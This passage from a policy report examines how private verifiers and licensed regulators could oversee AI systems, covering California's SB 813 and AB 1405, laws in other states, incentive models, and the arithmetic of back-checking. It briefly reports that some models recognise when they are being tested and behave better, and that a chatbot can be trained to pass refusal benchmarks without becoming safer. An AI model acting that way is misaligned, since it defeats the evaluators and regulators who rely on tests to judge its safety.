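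Hadfield and Clark expect competition to attract investment in tools for testing AI, which they think governments are poor at developing. They are also dissatisfied with the usual alternative of leaving the details to standards organisations. The international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to set objectives such as fairness but lets the company decide what counts as fair. Most of the experts who write such standards work for the industry, although many of the choices they make are political. The standards are also hard for the public to obtain. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts.

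A private regulator could also work across borders. A maker of facial-recognition software could hire one regulator that several countries have licensed, and each country would still decide which regulators' methods it trusts.

### Lenient verifiers and rare disasters

Companies may hire whichever regulator asks the least of them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises this objection to most current proposals, because developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites credit rating agencies as a precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. As a result, securities backed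 by risky mortgages received top ratings. The government had designated the agencies, but its approval alone did not keep them honest.

Hadfield and Clark answer that a lenient regulator would lose its licence when its clients missed the government's target. That could work for car accidents, which happen often enough to count, but not for rare disasters. Suppose a private regulator supervises 100 AI models, and the government accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that each one causes a disaster. If lax supervision made that chance ten times as high, about nine years out of ten would still pass without a disaster, so the government would probably have no bad results to act on until a disaster had happened.

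For such risks, Hadfield and Clark would have experts judge the regulator's methods. In their example, a government panel licenses companies that test whether AI models could help terrorists make biological weapons. The panel decides what counts as "high confidence" that a model is safe and frequently re-examines the companies' technology. This is reasonable, but it gives up part of the original advantage because the government again needs people who understand the technology in detail.

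Governments can also set targets for test results. A Chinese standard requires chatbots to refuse at least 95% of the test questions they should refuse, and at most 5% of those they should answer. Anyone with the questions can check whether a chatbot meets these targets, but Hadfield and Clark point out that the standard's effect on the quality and cost of the systems is unknown. A company could also train its chatbot on similar questions without making it safer in other conversations.

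Private regulators may grow too close to the AI companies they regulate, even if those companies don't shop around for a regulator. Kalkar and colleagues write that few people are qualified to evaluate advanced AI, and that many of them move in the same professional and social circles as the companies' staff.

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a client's risk has to pay for the mistake, so it has a reason to examine the client carefully. However, an insurer, like a fined company, can't lose more than it owns, so it may charge too little to cover disasters large enough to bankrupt it.

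### Paying regulators to be vigilant

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used evolutionary game theory to test how a government should reward private regulators. In their model, each regulator chooses whether to invest in good testing, and one that doesn't detects nothing. AI companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. In the most interesting case, good testing deters companies from cutting corners, so they behave safely only under a regulator that has invested in it.

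Suppose good testing costs a regulator 1 per client and the government's payment is 2 per client. The regulator's profit then depends on when the government pays:

| When the government pays | Profit with good testing | Profit without it |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 2 |
| Only when the regulator catches unsafe behaviour | −1 | 0 |
| Always, unless the regulator missed unsafe behaviour | 1 | 0 |

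Only the last rule, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant incentive", makes good testing worthwhile. The second rule, a bounty, fails because a good regulator deters unsafe behaviour and then has none left to catch. Alechina and colleagues' website had the same problem, since its checkers earned nothing unless some agents broke the norm.

The last row assumes that the government discovers every failure. If it discovers only a share q of them, a regulator without good testing still collects its payment when a failure goes undiscovered. Investing then pays only if q times the payment exceeds the cost of good testing. A government that discovers 10% of failures would have to pay more than ten times that cost. A government that licenses private regulators therefore still needs public inspectors, and Bova and colleagues stress that it needs a strong capacity of its own to monitor AI.

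In simulations, regulatory markets did better than direct government regulation at reducing risk without slowing harmless projects. But the model matches companies with regulators instead of letting them choose, so it can't test the objection that companies would pick lenient ones. It also assumes that companies can tell a good regulator from a poor one.

### California's voluntary system

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws on private verifiers. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register.

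SB 813 takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency then has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating IVOs. Applicants must demonstrate their expertise, describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and be independent of the companies they assess. An IVO can accept payment from those companies at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. However, a company that dislikes its assessment can still hire a different IVO next time, as factories in Gujarat could under the old system.

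Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. The grounds it must consider include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses, but not a high rate of accidents among the systems an IVO has assessed. This is a major difference from Hadfield and Clark's proposal, in which a private regulator keeps its licence by achieving results the government has set. SB 813 sets no such results, and each IVO proposes its own measures of risk.

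The other major difference is that no company has to hire an IVO. Early versions of SB 813 offered legal protection to companies that volunteered. At first, certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the law as passed, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

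Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for a stronger reward, under which developers that volunteered for private oversight would not be liable when customers misused their models. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* lists a trusted signal and legal clarity as the benefits of verification. California's law provides less legal clarity than Fathom wanted, so fewer companies may volunteer. But a victim's claim doesn't fail just because a lenient IVO approved the system.

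AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. As set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it requires the agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law without registering. Registered auditors have to follow several rules:

- They cannot audit systems or controls that they helped to design or operate.
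- They cannot assign anyone who held a responsible role in the same matter at the client within the previous 12 months.
- Staff cannot negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards.
- Their reports must describe anything they could not assess and any important gaps in their access.
- They must keep the evidence for their results for at least ten years.

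Accountants who follow their own profession's standards are exempt from some of these rules.

The auditor gives the report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require either to publish it or send it to the state, so a company can keep a bad result private, as some employers in New York did. The agency can investigate an auditor after a report of misconduct and remove the auditor from the registry. But outsiders who never see an audit have little basis for a complaint. The auditor's employees are probably the best source of complaints, and the law protects them from retaliation. Neither law requires back-checks.

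The legislature had considered a more ambitious system. The July bill analysis *SB 813* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes a commission that would have written safety standards for AI. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to write standards for every use of AI. The final law replaced the commission with the agency and with working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

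The analysis also quotes trade associations that called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" as an organised field, without standard procedures or rules of conduct. Despite several attempts, California had not yet passed a law requiring independent audits of AI. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that the new laws were a first step towards requiring more audits.

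### Other states and the federal government

Kalkar and colleagues compare California's laws with those of other states and with proposals in Congress:

| Law or proposal | Companies covered | Duty to undergo checks | Who approves the verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Any that volunteer | None | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Any that volunteer | None | Department of Consumer Protection |
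| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Once a year from 2028 | No named authority |
| Congress, FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced | Very large frontier developers | Every six months | Department of Commerce |

Connecticut's pilot, enacted in May 2026, is closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal than California's law is, because the state sets the standards for acceptable risk. The department may approve up to five IVOs. Companies that an IVO has verified can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

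Illinois's law applies to developers of the most advanced models with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether they have complied. The developer therefore writes much of the norm. The law gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, and it lets the state's attorney general and emergency management agency read the auditors' reports. A developer publishes only a summary, but unlike a company in California, it can't hide a bad result from the state. The law's weak point is the choice of auditor, because no authority licenses auditors in advance, though they must be competent and financially independent.

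In June 2026, two members of Congress released a draft bill under which a federal centre would license IVOs to audit frontier developers twice a year. It would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, removing one reason for them to be careful. The FRONTIER AI Act followed in July. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the revised version of that act sets no binding federal safety standards but would let the government block dangerous models. Congress has not passed it.

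Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX voluntarily agreed, under an accord with the White House, to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before those standards are settled. Kalkar and colleagues criticise the accord for endorsing a system in which companies choose and pay for their own evaluations.

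### One version in one setting

A certificate is useful only if people know what it covers. Kalkar and colleagues, who work in AI evaluation, argue that a finding should apply only to the version, tools, users and purpose that the IVO examined. If an IVO finds that a purchasing agent respects its limit when buying office supplies, that doesn't show it would do so when buying chemicals for a laboratory. A new version of the underlying model would also require a review. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a yearly certificate could be several versions out of date.

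To reach a finding, the IVO needs to learn from the developer how it trained and tested the model. It also needs the operator's logs, complaints and records of how people use the agent, if they exist. When Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment agency for data about an automated system, the agency, which depended on an outside developer, could not provide complete and timely answers. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to require developers to share information with an IVO that is assessing someone else's product.

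One proposal is to settle access before the tests begin. The IVO would write a plan listing its questions, its methods and the evidence it needs, and an oversight body would decide whether the requests were proportionate. An arbitrator would resolve disputes. If the company still didn't provide the evidence, the IVO could issue a finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a company couldn't pass by withholding records.

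In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to employees'. This could reveal much more than a short test from outside, but Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing the findings have already put the evaluators' independence in doubt. Even with better access, some tests may be unreliable because some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better than in ordinary use. Verifiers should therefore also examine records of live operation.

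To keep companies from choosing their own verifiers, Kalkar and colleagues recommend a compulsory fund similar to the central fund in Gujarat. Companies would pay fees based on the size and complexity of the assessment. A separate administrator would assign the work by rotation or competitive bidding, comparing prices only among qualified bidders. A company could object to an IVO over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but could not pick a replacement. IVOs would receive the same payment whatever they found.

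In the United States, drug companies' fees already help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and listed companies fund the board that inspects their auditors. That board examines parts of the auditors' work, and Kalkar and colleagues want similar inspections of IVOs. An oversight body would review a random sample of assessments, plus any that have serious consequences or have prompted credible complaints. A reserve in the fund would pay to repeat tests.

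### The arithmetic of two tiers

Suppose a million agent deployments each need one check a year. If 1,000 licensed verifiers check 1,000 deployments each, and the regulator back-checks 1% of them, the regulator does 10,000 checks instead of a million. At 40 hours per check, it needs about 220 full-time inspectors, while the verifiers need about 22,000 in total, or 22 each. Licensing moves most of the work out of the regulator's budget, but the total number of checks rises slightly, to 1.01 million, and still grows in proportion to the number of deployments.

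The regulator's own work also grows in proportion if it keeps back-checking 1%. With ten million deployments, it would have to carry out 100,000 back-checks. If it instead made ten back-checks per verifier, the same 1,000 verifiers would still require only 10,000. Ten are enough to expose a verifier that often files false reports, but not one that does so occasionally:

| Share of a verifier's reports that are false | Chance that ten back-checks include a false one |
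|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 30% | 97% |

If a verifier has falsified ten of its 1,000 reports, the regulator would have to back-check about 260 at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one false report. It can check fewer by combining a smaller random sample with suspicious reports, such as those on systems that later attracted complaints.

If a new model appeared every two months and every deployment had to be rechecked each time, the verifiers would have to carry out six million checks a year and employ about 133,000 people. Automated compliance tools could make each check much cheaper but would not reduce the number of checks. With only five verifiers, the maximum in Connecticut's pilot, each would be responsible for 200,000 deployments, and the state could hardly revoke a licence without leaving a fifth of all deployments unchecked.

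None of the American laws requires checks on this scale. Illinois's audits and the federal proposals apply to a few developers and focus on catastrophic risks from their models. An IVO in California or Connecticut could assess a company's purchasing agents, but only if the company asked. Other countries also have little in place. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed have relatively stable arrangements for controlling what deployed AI systems are permitted to do.

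Requiring independent verification for every agent would be expensive and mostly pointless. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that lawmakers decide which uses need it based on how severe and reversible the possible harm is, how much autonomy the system has and whether existing oversight is good enough. The same model may need an IVO when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. By these criteria, an agent that orders printer paper within a spending limit probably wouldn't need a verifier, but one that can sign a ten-year lease might.
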